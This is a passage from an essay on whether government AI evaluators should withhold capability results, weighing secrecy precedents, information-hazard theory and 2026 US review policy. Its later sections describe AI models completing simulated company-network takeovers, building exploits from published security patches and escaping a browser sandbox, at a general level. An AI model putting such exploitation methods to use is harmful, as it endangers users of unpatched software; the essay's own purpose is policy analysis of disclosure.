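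However, the panel also wrote that "the most important fact about a technology is probably its very existence", because once one country proves that something is possible, others can invest in it with confidence. An AI capability result is this kind of fact. But the panel thought that concealing the existence of a military technology was usually impractical, and gave the atomic bomb as its example. The explosion revealed the bomb's basic character, and trained scientists could guess much of the rest from known physics.

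President Reagan adopted part of this approach in 1985. His National Security Decision Directive 189 stated that the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that any exceptions should be controlled through classification. Agencies were to decide whether a project needed classifying before funding it, so that researchers would know the rules at the start. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the directive's definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Most of the work inside AI companies would probably fall outside that definition.

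### The order of June 2026

By 2026 the American government was reviewing AI models as well as research findings. Officials who review a model before its release help decide who may use it, while those who review a finding before publication decide who may know about it. A government can block a model whose test results are already public, or suppress the test results of a model that everyone can use.

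President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, mainly concerns models. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The public might have to wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the limited release to partners.

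The order left the definition of a covered frontier model to a classified benchmarking process, which would measure models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold. The director of the NSA would decide which models had crossed it, after consulting other officials. The order stated that nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing or preclearance for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

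The only clause on findings directs the agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not mention the public or set a standard for what is appropriate. The order also does not distinguish between a benchmark's questions and its scores. Officials may have good reason to keep the questions secret, since a developer who knows them can train a model to answer them, but that reason does not apply to the scores.

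The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other gaps. A developer could decline to take part, officials could set the criteria too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to discover the risks. The government's own systems would also hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats, so attackers could target those systems to steal the information the review was meant to protect.

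About a week after the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI, a civilian unit of the Commerce Department, continued testing models internally. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by the Hindustan Times, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others in the administration were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, publicly argued for giving it more resources. The reports of the halt and the dispute came from unnamed people, and a White House spokeswoman replied that the administration was working closely together.

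CAISI had little protection against such an instruction. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements giving its parent institute access to major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The halt was also broader than most earlier reviews. The NSA and the biosecurity board had looked at particular papers, and the physicists had at least chosen a subject they believed was dangerous. CAISI's assessments included comparisons of model performance, some of which would presumably be of little use to an attacker. Under a general halt, nobody had to decide whether a particular assessment would help an adversary. The joint report on Kimi K3, published in July, shows that the halt was not absolute, but not who approved the exception or why.

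### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside the United States as well as abroad, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, which can find security flaws in software. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so it had to shut the models down for everyone. The article summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument in *Lawfare* that the government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a security asset but no coherent rules about when to use that power.

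The department relied on export control law, which it could use regardless of what the June order said about voluntary participation. This casts doubt on how voluntary participation is, because a developer deciding whether to submit a model for review would know that the government had recently used that law to stop another company's models.

The directive restricted access to the two models but did not review findings about them, and much of the evidence about them stayed public. Anthropic's system card for the models, for instance, lists weaknesses that Britain's AISI had found. Cutting off users did nothing to stop an adversary from learning what Mythos 5 could do, but the published findings mattered much less if officials were worried about an adversary using it.

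Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration later approved a wider release.

CAISI's test results seem to have had little influence on either decision. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the outcome depended mainly on a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Officials may have privately weighed a measured benefit to an adversary against the harm of losing the models, but they have published no such reasoning.

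### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but did not release it. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting advanced models. They wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they mainly worried that customers would turn to Chinese open-weight models if a secret American process could cut off American ones without warning. If the senators are right, a secret review meant to deny an adversary an advantage could increase the use of that adversary's products.

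The White House's AI testing framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the government gave 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the records revealed very little. In early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

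Keeping the framework secret is different from withholding a capability result, because the framework is a set of rules for companies and officials. A criminal would gain something from knowing exactly how the government tests a model, and perhaps from knowing the threshold, if it showed him which models officials considered dangerous. It is much harder to see what he would gain from knowing how many days' notice a company gets or how it can appeal.

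Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for public criteria that define which capabilities trigger a review and how severe a problem must be to count as a national-security emergency rather than something the company can fix itself. The criteria would also set a notice period and let companies appeal an order or ask for it to be narrowed. Wartime censors gave broadcasters a public list of restricted subjects and a right of appeal without revealing ship locations to the enemy.

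Critics have also questioned whether the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The text of the June order contradicts this claim, but the shutdown of Anthropic's models supports it. Without access to the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a company faces consequences for refusing to take part.

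Another open question is whether companies may show a new model to foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed this in October among the things that the framework's secrecy leaves unclear, along with which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it. The answer matters most to AISI, which needs early access to test models before they go on sale. If American officials had to finish their tests first, AISI would have less time for its own, even if the rule never stopped it from publishing anything. The framework has not completely prevented AISI from getting early access, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November.

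Early access for AISI can also benefit the United States. Transformer notes that the British and American centres have an agreement to share research and testing. It also found that the published documents for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found weaknesses and reported them privately. But while CAISI is silent, AISI's published work, including its cyber results, is one of the few government sources that outsiders can check.

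### A new name and a new boss

By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The centre had no permanent director. The White House had forced one out in April, within days of his appointment, and his replacement had resigned after a few months.

Public assessments had not resumed by 8 November, when Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. Officials had linked the halt to putting the June order into effect, but the administration had finished the main framework three months before the report. Either officials considered the work still incomplete, or the halt had continued after its stated reason no longer applied. Nobody appears to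 have set an end date, which was also a problem with the patent secrecy orders.

In October, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, a benchmark it had developed in partnership with CAISSI. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The roughly 30 advanced models Scale tested were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Scale also found that models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

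Scale described the test and gave overall scores but withheld the data, mainly so that developers could not train their models on the questions. CAISSI could publish some results in the same way without releasing its tests, although a score can itself be sensitive if it would help a poisoner choose a model. Because Scale published these findings itself, they do not show that the centre can issue its own assessments again.

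In October the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made AI decisions, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November, two former government officials had told the Associated Press that White House staff had asked the centre's officials to report to them informally.

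Supporters of the change think it could bring more attention and money to the centre, which receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics fear that political officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of concerns such as privacy and consumer protection. There is no public evidence so far that anyone has altered a finding. But the three officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and to Cairncross, who helped deliver the instruction to stop publishing.

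## Can a result that anyone can already see justifiably be withheld?

Some capability results, such as those in the joint British and American report on Kimi K3, concern systems that outsiders can test themselves. If the halt on CAISI's publications had stopped that report too, the public would have lost the official findings, but an adversary could still have found out what the model could do.

The case for withholding a result rests on four premises:

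1. Publication would give the adversary something he lacks.
2. That thing would help him do harm.
3. Withholding the result would keep it from him.
4. Other people would lose less from the silence than it saves.

Withholding a result is justified only if all four premises are true. Hiding a result from a criminal is pointless if he already knows it, or will know it next week whatever the reviewer decides, even if it would be extremely useful to him. The any-value reading of the enemy-benefit test checks only the second premise. The added-value reading also checks the first and third, and the net-value reading checks all four.

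The more visible a result already is, the more doubtful it is that the adversary lacks it or that silence would keep it from him.

### Degrees of visibility

A result is most visible when someone has already published it. Once the Kimi K3 report was out, an agency that withheld similar findings of its own would have kept very little from an adversary, unless those findings went beyond the report.

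Sometimes any user could observe a result, but nobody has written it up. How much a write-up would help an adversary depends on how hard the result is to observe. A customer can find out in a few minutes whether a chatbot writes convincing emails in Portuguese, but finding out whether it can take over a company's network takes far more time, money and skill. Customers also see only the version on sale, which may have safeguards that the tested version lacked, as was the case with the Astra models.

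Other results are reported but unconfirmed. A newspaper may quote unnamed employees about an unreleased model, or a company may praise a product that nobody outside the company has tested. An adversary can read these claims but doesn't know how far to trust them.

The least visible results are those that someone could infer from scattered public facts but that nobody has yet inferred. People who want to publish can easily exaggerate how visible such a result is. *Protecting Sensitive Information* (Boyd, 2011) describes a team of Australian scientists who added a gene to the mousepox virus in the late 1990s, hoping to create a contraceptive that would spread among mice. Instead the altered virus killed the mice, including many that were immune to the ordinary virus. The scientists and the journal's editors decided to publish, partly because the crucial elements of the research had already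 appeared elsewhere. But the scientists had been trying to make a contraceptive, so the outcome can't have been obvious from the earlier papers.

Visibility also changes with time. A commenter on the forum post *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* thinks that if someone tells him a dangerous idea he would have discovered on his own a week later, he should have to keep it secret for only a week. Similarly, if a criminal would discover a result within a week anyway, withholding it delays the criminal by a week at most.

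### Official confirmation

People who favour withholding a visible result can reply that publication adds to what outsiders can see, for example by officially confirming it. A rumour is more useful to an adversary once somebody who knows the truth confirms it. American judges have relied on this idea since the 1970s, mostly in cases about the CIA.

Victor Marchetti, a former CIA official, and John Marks, formerly of the State Department, had both signed secrecy agreements before they wrote a book about intelligence work. The CIA demanded 339 deletions, later reduced to 168, and the publisher, Knopf, went to court. Marchetti and Marks argued that some of the material had already appeared in magazines. In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, Haynsworth (1975) rejected this argument because readers are unsure of reports from uncertain sources but would believe an official in a position to know.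 He concluded that classified information was not in the public domain until the government officially disclosed it.

Haynsworth had another reason for this rule. Marks had refused five times to say whether he was the unnamed source for the magazine articles. If leaks counted as publication, an official could leak a secret to a reporter and then cite the article as permission to publish the secret himself.

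The judge accepted that the argument would not hold for information so widely circulated and believed that confirmation "would add nothing to its weight". But he thought courts were badly placed to identify such cases and left them to a committee of officials. Judges later applied the rule strictly. *Federal Court Supports CIA on 1974 Knopf Book* reports that congressional hearings and news articles, most of them from before the book came out, had placed an American listening station at Sidi Yahia in Morocco. Judge Gasch ruled that these disclosures did not amount to official declassification.

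*Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990) addressed whether information can still be withheld after an official disclosure. Alan Fitzgibbon, a historian, used the Freedom of Information Act to request CIA records on the 1956 disappearance of Jesús de Galíndez, a critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo. One dispute was over the location of a CIA station, which a congressional committee had revealed in a 1975 report.

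Sentelle (1990), in *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency*, applied a rule with three conditions. A court can force an agency to release information that the government has "officially acknowledged" only if:

- the information requested is as specific as the information already released;
- it matches that information, including the period it covers;
- the earlier release was official and documented.

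Fitzgibbon's request failed because the committee had confirmed a CIA presence in the Dominican Republic in 1960 and 1961, but his documents concerned 1956. The lower court had seen no reason why confirming an earlier presence would cause more embarrassment. Sentelle replied that the question was harm, and that Congress had given the CIA's director the job of assessing it.

It also matters who disclosed the information. In the D.C. Circuit case *Frugone v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1999), the government's personnel office had acknowledged a man's relationship with the CIA, but the judges did not think this obliged the CIA to acknowledge it too.

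The Supreme Court endorsed a similar argument in 2022, in a case about Abu Zubaydah's detention at an alleged CIA site in Poland. NAAG's *Supreme Court Report United States v. Zubaydah* notes that the European Court of Human Rights had already concluded that the site was in Poland, and that the CIA's contractors had testified or written about much of his treatment. A lower court thought this made the information public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine*, the Supreme Court reversed, partly because the supposed public knowledge was unconfirmed and might still be untrue.

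In Zubaydah's case, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) recorded the CIA director's argument that foreign intelligence services cooperate on the understanding that their relationships with the agency will stay secret. Polish officials would have minded confirmation of the site even if every terrorist already knew about it, so the harm did not depend on an enemy learning anything. An AI evaluator may also have promised a developer confidentiality, but keeping that promise is a different reason for withholding a result than denying information to an adversary.

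Withholding a result because publication would confirm it is justified when an adversary doubts the result, the publisher is in a position to know, and certainty would lead the adversary to do something more harmful. A government assessment of a secret model might meet all three conditions. An assessment of an open-weight model usually would not, because an adversary who doubts the result can download the model and test it.

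### Attention

Publication can help an adversary without telling him anything new. Bostrom (2011) calls this an attention hazard in *Information Hazards*, a classification of the ways true information can cause harm. Merely drawing attention to a powerful idea or piece of data can increase risk, even when it is already "known". He reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a huge search, and anyone who points to the most promising options shortens it.

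The best evidence comes from a 1999 memo by al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri, which Boyd quotes. Zawahiri admitted that his group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that people could make them from easily available materials. He must already have heard of poison gas, so he meant that other people's fear had made him take it seriously.

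The memo shows that publicity changed what one terrorist group considered, but not that this led to an attack. It also suggests that the danger came more from repeated public alarm than from any technical finding. If so, the argument applies to a minister's speech about AI hacking at least as much as to a table of test scores, although reviewers rarely check such speeches for attention hazards.

There is some evidence that publicity doesn't always lead to imitation. In October 2002 two snipers killed ten people around Washington from a converted car. The shootings were heavily publicised, needed little skill and were easy to imitate, yet Boyd, who favours more restraint, conceded in 2011 that nobody had repeated them. Publicity may matter less to people who already have a plan they like.

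The risk of drawing an adversary's attention to an option is a good reason to withhold a result if he has overlooked that option, it is better than his current ones, and publication would make him noticeably more likely to find it. It is a poor reason when the subject is already well known. By the time AISI published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had announced the model and described its hacking abilities in detail, so an attacker who followed the news would already have known that AI could help him break into computers.

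Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom points out that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable, as Flyorov did when American papers on fission disappeared. In 2010 the Pentagon bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of *Operation Dark Heart*, a former intelligence officer's memoir of Afghanistan, but dozens of advance copies were already in circulation. According to Boyd, readers could compare them with the censored second printing and see exactly which passages the government considered sensitive, and the publicity made the book a bestseller.

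### Putting the pieces together

Facts that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. In *Fitzgibbon*, Sentelle quoted earlier decisions that compared intelligence to a jigsaw puzzle, in which a piece of no obvious importance may help someone fit other pieces together.

Boyd uses the same idea to criticise the journal *PNAS* for publishing the milk-supply paper that had worried American health officials. The president of the National Academy of Sciences defended publication by saying that a terrorist could find all the useful information "through a simple Google search". Boyd calls this defence spurious, because someone still has to think of the attack and combine the facts. But if the defence was true, an adversary only had to combine the facts, and the crucial question is how hard that is.

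In the "Nth Country" experiment of 1964, the US government asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a bomb using only published literature. Officials judged the final design workable. Boyd presents this as evidence of how dangerous open information can be when someone assembles it. It is also evidence that withholding an assembled version would not stop a determined state, since three newcomers managed without one. An assembled version would mainly help people with less training or less time.

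The case for withholding a result based on public information is stronger when combining the pieces takes unusual skill or a lot of labour. Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University, used public information to map the fibre-optic cables that connect American industry. A user could click on a bank in Manhattan and see which communication lines ran into it. After government officials intervened, the university allowed only general summaries of the research to be published. This was a sensible compromise because it withheld the map, which was the sensitive part, but still let readers learn that such a map was possible and that the network had weak points.

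A result can't justifiably be withheld just because it gathers scattered public facts. For example, a table of scores that AI companies have already posted on their own websites gathers such facts, but an attacker could make the same table in an afternoon.

The best-known legal case about assembled information concerned the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, used public information and interviews with experts to work out roughly how the bomb works. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, prepared to publish his article and sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The government went to court to stop publication. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month.

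The magazine argued that the workings of the bomb were no longer secret and that everything in the article was already in the public domain, according to Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). *The United States vs. The Progressive* reproduces parts of the statements submitted to the court. One expert wrote that a reader could work out everything in the article from well-known physical principles, and that every textbook on thermodynamics covered one of the disputed topics. But another document described the article as a more comprehensive, accurate and detailed summary of the bomb than anything yet published. Both could be right, because an article can be the first to bring together facts that are already public.

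LexPlug's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* explains that Judge Warren allowed the ban because he thought publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to national security, and because the Atomic Energy Act prohibited the disclosure. But a writer whom the case had inspired to civil disobedience soon published similar information elsewhere, and the government gave up. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the appeal was dismissed on 1 October, so the appeal judges never decided whether combining public facts can make them secret.

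Hugh DeWitt, a retired government physicist, thought officials had caused much of the trouble themselves. He said that if the Department of Energy had replied with its usual "no comment", the article would have appeared and people would quickly have forgotten it. By going to court, the department implicitly confirmed that Morland had got something right.

### Precise measurements

An evaluator can give a number for a capability of which users may have only a rough impression. That number may help an adversary choose between options.

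Boyd describes a study of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Steering-wheel locks lead thieves to steal a neighbour's car instead, but Lojack reduced theft overall, because thieves knew that some cars had it and could not tell which. Micah Lowenthal has argued that the same applies to radiation detectors at ports and borders. A smuggler who knows where they are can go somewhere else, but uncertainty might stop him from trying.

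For AI, the closest equivalent is a table showing which model's safeguards are easiest to get around. Publishing it would show a criminal where to start. But Lojack works because a thief who picks the wrong car may go to prison. Someone who picks the wrong chatbot may lose only a few minutes and the price of a subscription, and can then try another.

A measurement is worth withholding if the adversary's choice depends on it and he can't easily make it himself. The failure rate of a bank's fraud-detection system might qualify, since every test risks alerting the bank. A chatbot's score on a school mathematics exam would not, because any user can give it the exam and the score doesn't help anyone do harm.

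### Explanations

Observers can see that something works without knowing why. In August 1945 everyone knew that an atomic bomb was possible. That month the US government published the Smyth Report, an unclassified history of the project that had built the bomb. Officials decided that the report revealed nothing vital, but the physicist Leó Szilárd said that it "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel".

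The historian Michael Gordin, whom Boyd quotes, thinks the officials were wrong. He calls the report perhaps the most important single source of American information for the Soviet bomb project, which distributed 30,000 copies of a translation to its research institutes. But he says that without it the Soviets would have had to write their own guidebook. So on his account, withholding the report would have delayed them but not stopped them.

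An explanation helps an adversary if it lets him repeat or extend a result he could previously only observe, and if he has the people and equipment to do so. An AI company that explained why a certain kind of prompt defeats its safeguards might help attackers invent new prompts after it had blocked the old ones. Anthropic's explanation of the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was less risky because the developers had already published a fix, and a skilled attacker can often work out the flaw from the fix.

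This reply, like those about assembly and measurement, concerns a part of a publication that outsiders cannot already see. A reviewer can often remove that part and release the rest, as George Mason University did with Gorman's research. Concerns about attention and official confirmation are harder to resolve by editing, because even a bare statement of the result may cause the harm.

### Legal power and moral justification

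The American cases show when a government may keep quiet or silence somebody else. They do not show that it should.

Judges often decline to check an agency's claims of harm. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a study for Department of Energy officials who classify information, notes that as of 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld, on the merits, a lower court's rejection of an agency's claim that documents were classified. In 1995 an appeals court upheld an order to release supposedly classified FBI information, but this was unique at the time. An agency's win in such a case is evidence that withholding was justified only if the agency persuaded the judges that harm was likely, and they may simply have trusted its judgment.

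These American rulings do not bind AISI, and they also depend on details that may be missing in AI. Haynsworth relied heavily on the secrecy agreements that Marchetti and Marks had signed. He thought strangers who repeated published material gave it no extra credibility. A university researcher who tests a model on sale is much more like one of these strangers than like a former CIA official. Fitzgibbon's case concerned whether an agency had to hand over its own records, not whether other people could publish what they knew.

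The US Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology with both civilian and military uses, generally don't apply to unclassified technology that someone has already made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. There are exceptions, including for some encryption software. A test score would rarely count as controlled technology anyway, because the term refers to information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The exclusion for published information reflects the common-sense view that there is little point in controlling what everyone can read. It doesn't automatically extend to a result that users could observe but nobody has released.

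Officials have sometimes restricted unclassified research. In 1982, days before a major engineering conference, the Department of Defense blocked the presentation of more than 100 unclassified papers because people from the Soviet bloc would attend.

A legal right to publish doesn't make publication responsible. In 2005 ABC News sent graduate students undercover to test security at nuclear research reactors on 25 American campuses. Six weeks before the broadcast, it told the universities and the government what it had found. This gave them time to improve security, and the public still learned about the problem. Boyd praises this as responsible reporting.

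### Three successes in ten attempts

The AI Security Institute's first results on Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, are a good test of the four premises. The institute had built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to complete takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

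The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

At the time, only Anthropic's chosen partners could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already made dramatic claims about the model, but it had a commercial interest in making it sound impressive, whereas AISI did not sell it. For an attacker without access, AISI's figure therefore mainly added confidence that the claims were broadly true. This might encourage him to steal a partner's login, or encourage a hostile state to spend more on a model of its own. But the figure did not immediately help him break into anything,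 and he could have got most of the same encouragement from Anthropic's announcement.

An attacker with access, such as a dishonest employee of one of the partners, could already try the model. The figure would give him a rough idea of how many attempts to make. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give him an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). But three successes in ten attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so his chance over five attempts could be anywhere from about 30% to over 99%. On a real network, his first failure might also alert the defenders.

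He could learn more from the fact that the model was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit, which suggests that spending more might be worthwhile. If the institute had been worried about this particular attacker, it could have published the success rate without the analysis of spending. But that would have made the success rate harder for everyone else to interpret, and he could have discovered the continued improvement himself by running the model for longer.

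The figure was most informative for defenders who could not test Mythos Preview themselves. A small manufacturer, for example, was unlikely to be on any private list of people AISI might warn. The published result gave it a reason to deal with old software and weak passwords before similar models became common, as AISI expected they would. AISI recommended regular security updates, strict control over who can use which systems, and thorough logging, and pointed organisations to Cyber Essentials, a government scheme for protecting against common online threats. A large bank with a full-time security team learned less, because its network was not much like the one in the test.

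Withholding the report would therefore have denied some confirmation of the model's abilities to attackers without access to it, and very little to those with access. It would also have deprived defenders of an independent warning. The premise that withholding prevents more harm than it causes looks false here. It would be more plausible if AISI had been the first to reveal that such a model existed, or if the report had included the commands the model used in its successful attacks.

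The same figure can apply to a model on general sale. AISI reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. An attacker can get access to such a model by paying for a subscription. If its safeguards are weak, he can discover its abilities directly, and publishing the figure only saves him from having to compare several models. If its safeguards are strong, he can learn from the figure that getting past them may be worth the effort. He then most needs to know how to get past them, and he can't learn that from a success rate.

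Putting a model on general sale helps defenders discover what it can do less than it helps criminals. Both can buy it, but they also need a network to test it on. A criminal can experiment on other people's networks without permission, while an honest company has to build a simulated one or risk damaging its own. The criminal may therefore find a capability that the defender misses. This makes publishing results more valuable when a dangerous model is on sale, even though anyone could in theory find out what it can do.

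A short delay might still be reasonable if the developer needed a few weeks to fix a weakness in its safeguards. The delay would have to end when the fix was ready, or on a fixed date if the developer made no progress, because customers could use the model for harm the whole time. Such measurements also go out of date quickly. In AISI's May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that the April version had failed to complete, in three of ten.

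## How much would an adversary gain, and how much would defenders lose?

AISI's figure for Mythos Preview probably helped defenders more than attackers, but that conclusion depended on details such as who could already use the model. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out which details matter when researchers decide whether to publish work that people could misuse. Its framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. Because it leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and the other benefits of publishing, it answers only part of the question that the net-value reading raises.

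### What decides who gains more

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. A fraudster could use the method to pose as a company's chief executive over the phone, as criminals had done by 2019 with older software.

Publishing a method gives a criminal little if he would have got it anyway. He might have the skill and equipment to discover it, or know another criminal who does. Another laboratory might be about to publish the same thing, and researchers often give this as a reason to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this reason and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every laboratory can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

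That rule makes sense if the whole field might agree to hold back, as American physicists did in 1940, but less sense if another publisher would never agree. A British reviewer who ignores a foreign company's plan to release the same method will overestimate what withholding it achieves.

To use a paper, the fraudster also has to notice it, understand it and have whatever else the method requires. Even defensive research can help him. If the laboratory publishes a detector for fake voices, he can keep adjusting his recordings until the detector accepts them.

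Publication therefore helps most the people who are skilled enough to apply knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Which skill level benefits most depends on what the laboratory releases. A brilliant scientific insight can help even a very capable state laboratory. Code mainly helps weaker groups, because strong ones can rewrite it from the paper, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train the model themselves. So a reviewer who is mainly worried about small-time criminals can release the paper and withhold the code.

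What defenders, such as the fraudster's bank, gain from publication also depends on whether they would have learned of the method anyway and whether they can use the knowledge. A warning adds little if everyone already expects the attack. Its benefit also depends on how many more people would start working on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. For example, a website's owner can fix the site for all its users at once, but no one can change how millions of people recognise a colleague's voice.

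### Software flaws, viruses and master keys

Software flaws do well on most of these points. Attackers have a good chance of finding a flaw on their own. A developer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update automatically. In February 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic reported them to Mozilla, the browser's developer, which sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in its next major version.

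Other fields have no such remedy. There is still no vaccine for HIV, so research that helped someone make a similar virus might not lead to any protection. A uranium centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security, where disclosure usually leads to a cheap fix.

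Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were making the same mistake. After OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, several people used arguments from computer security to defend openness. A team at the University of Washington published the code for Grover, a model designed to write fake news, partly so that others could build defences. One of the two Brown graduates who rebuilt GPT-2 objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

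A month is reasonable because it gives a developer time to write a patch, but much AI misuse exploits habits that nobody can patch. People trust a familiar voice, for example, because doing so is useful. Telling them to be suspicious of everything they read may make them distrust true information. Automatic detection has limits too. When Grover's creators used a detector to filter the articles Grover generated, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Screening telephone calls for fake voices could mean monitoring private conversations and flagging innocent callers.

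Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They didn't measure that fraction, and most of their examples involve fake text and fake voices.

By 2026 many of the results that worried reviewers concerned hacking, where the weaknesses are in software, so the comparison with computer security fits better than it did in 2020. A result about hacking is still harder to act on than a bug report, though easier than a warning about fake voices. AISI's finding that a model can take over a company network doesn't identify a line of code to correct, and thousands of organisations have to respond separately, each at its own expense.

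### When the fix reveals the flaw

AI has also weakened the case for disclosure in computer security. Few people used to have the expertise to work out a flaw from its patch in time to attack users who had not updated. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and it built working exploits from eight without help. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

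An attacker may not have to wait for the update. Firefox's developers publish code changes before the update reaches users. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 those changes and asked it to attack the version people were still using. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that the model took 12 to 48 hours each time. The exploit could read any file on a victim's computer once the victim visited a web page.

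The public fixes supplied only part of each attack. The model also had to find an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed, to escape the browser's protective "sandbox". The same approach failed against Chrome, even after Epoch AI spent about $100,000.

In another test, reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into an exploit. This took eight hours and $20.40, but only 20 minutes of a person's attention. If such results hold up, AI is widening the Goldilocks zone by letting less skilled people apply published knowledge. But experts ran these tests, and only a trial with novices could show how much a novice would gain.

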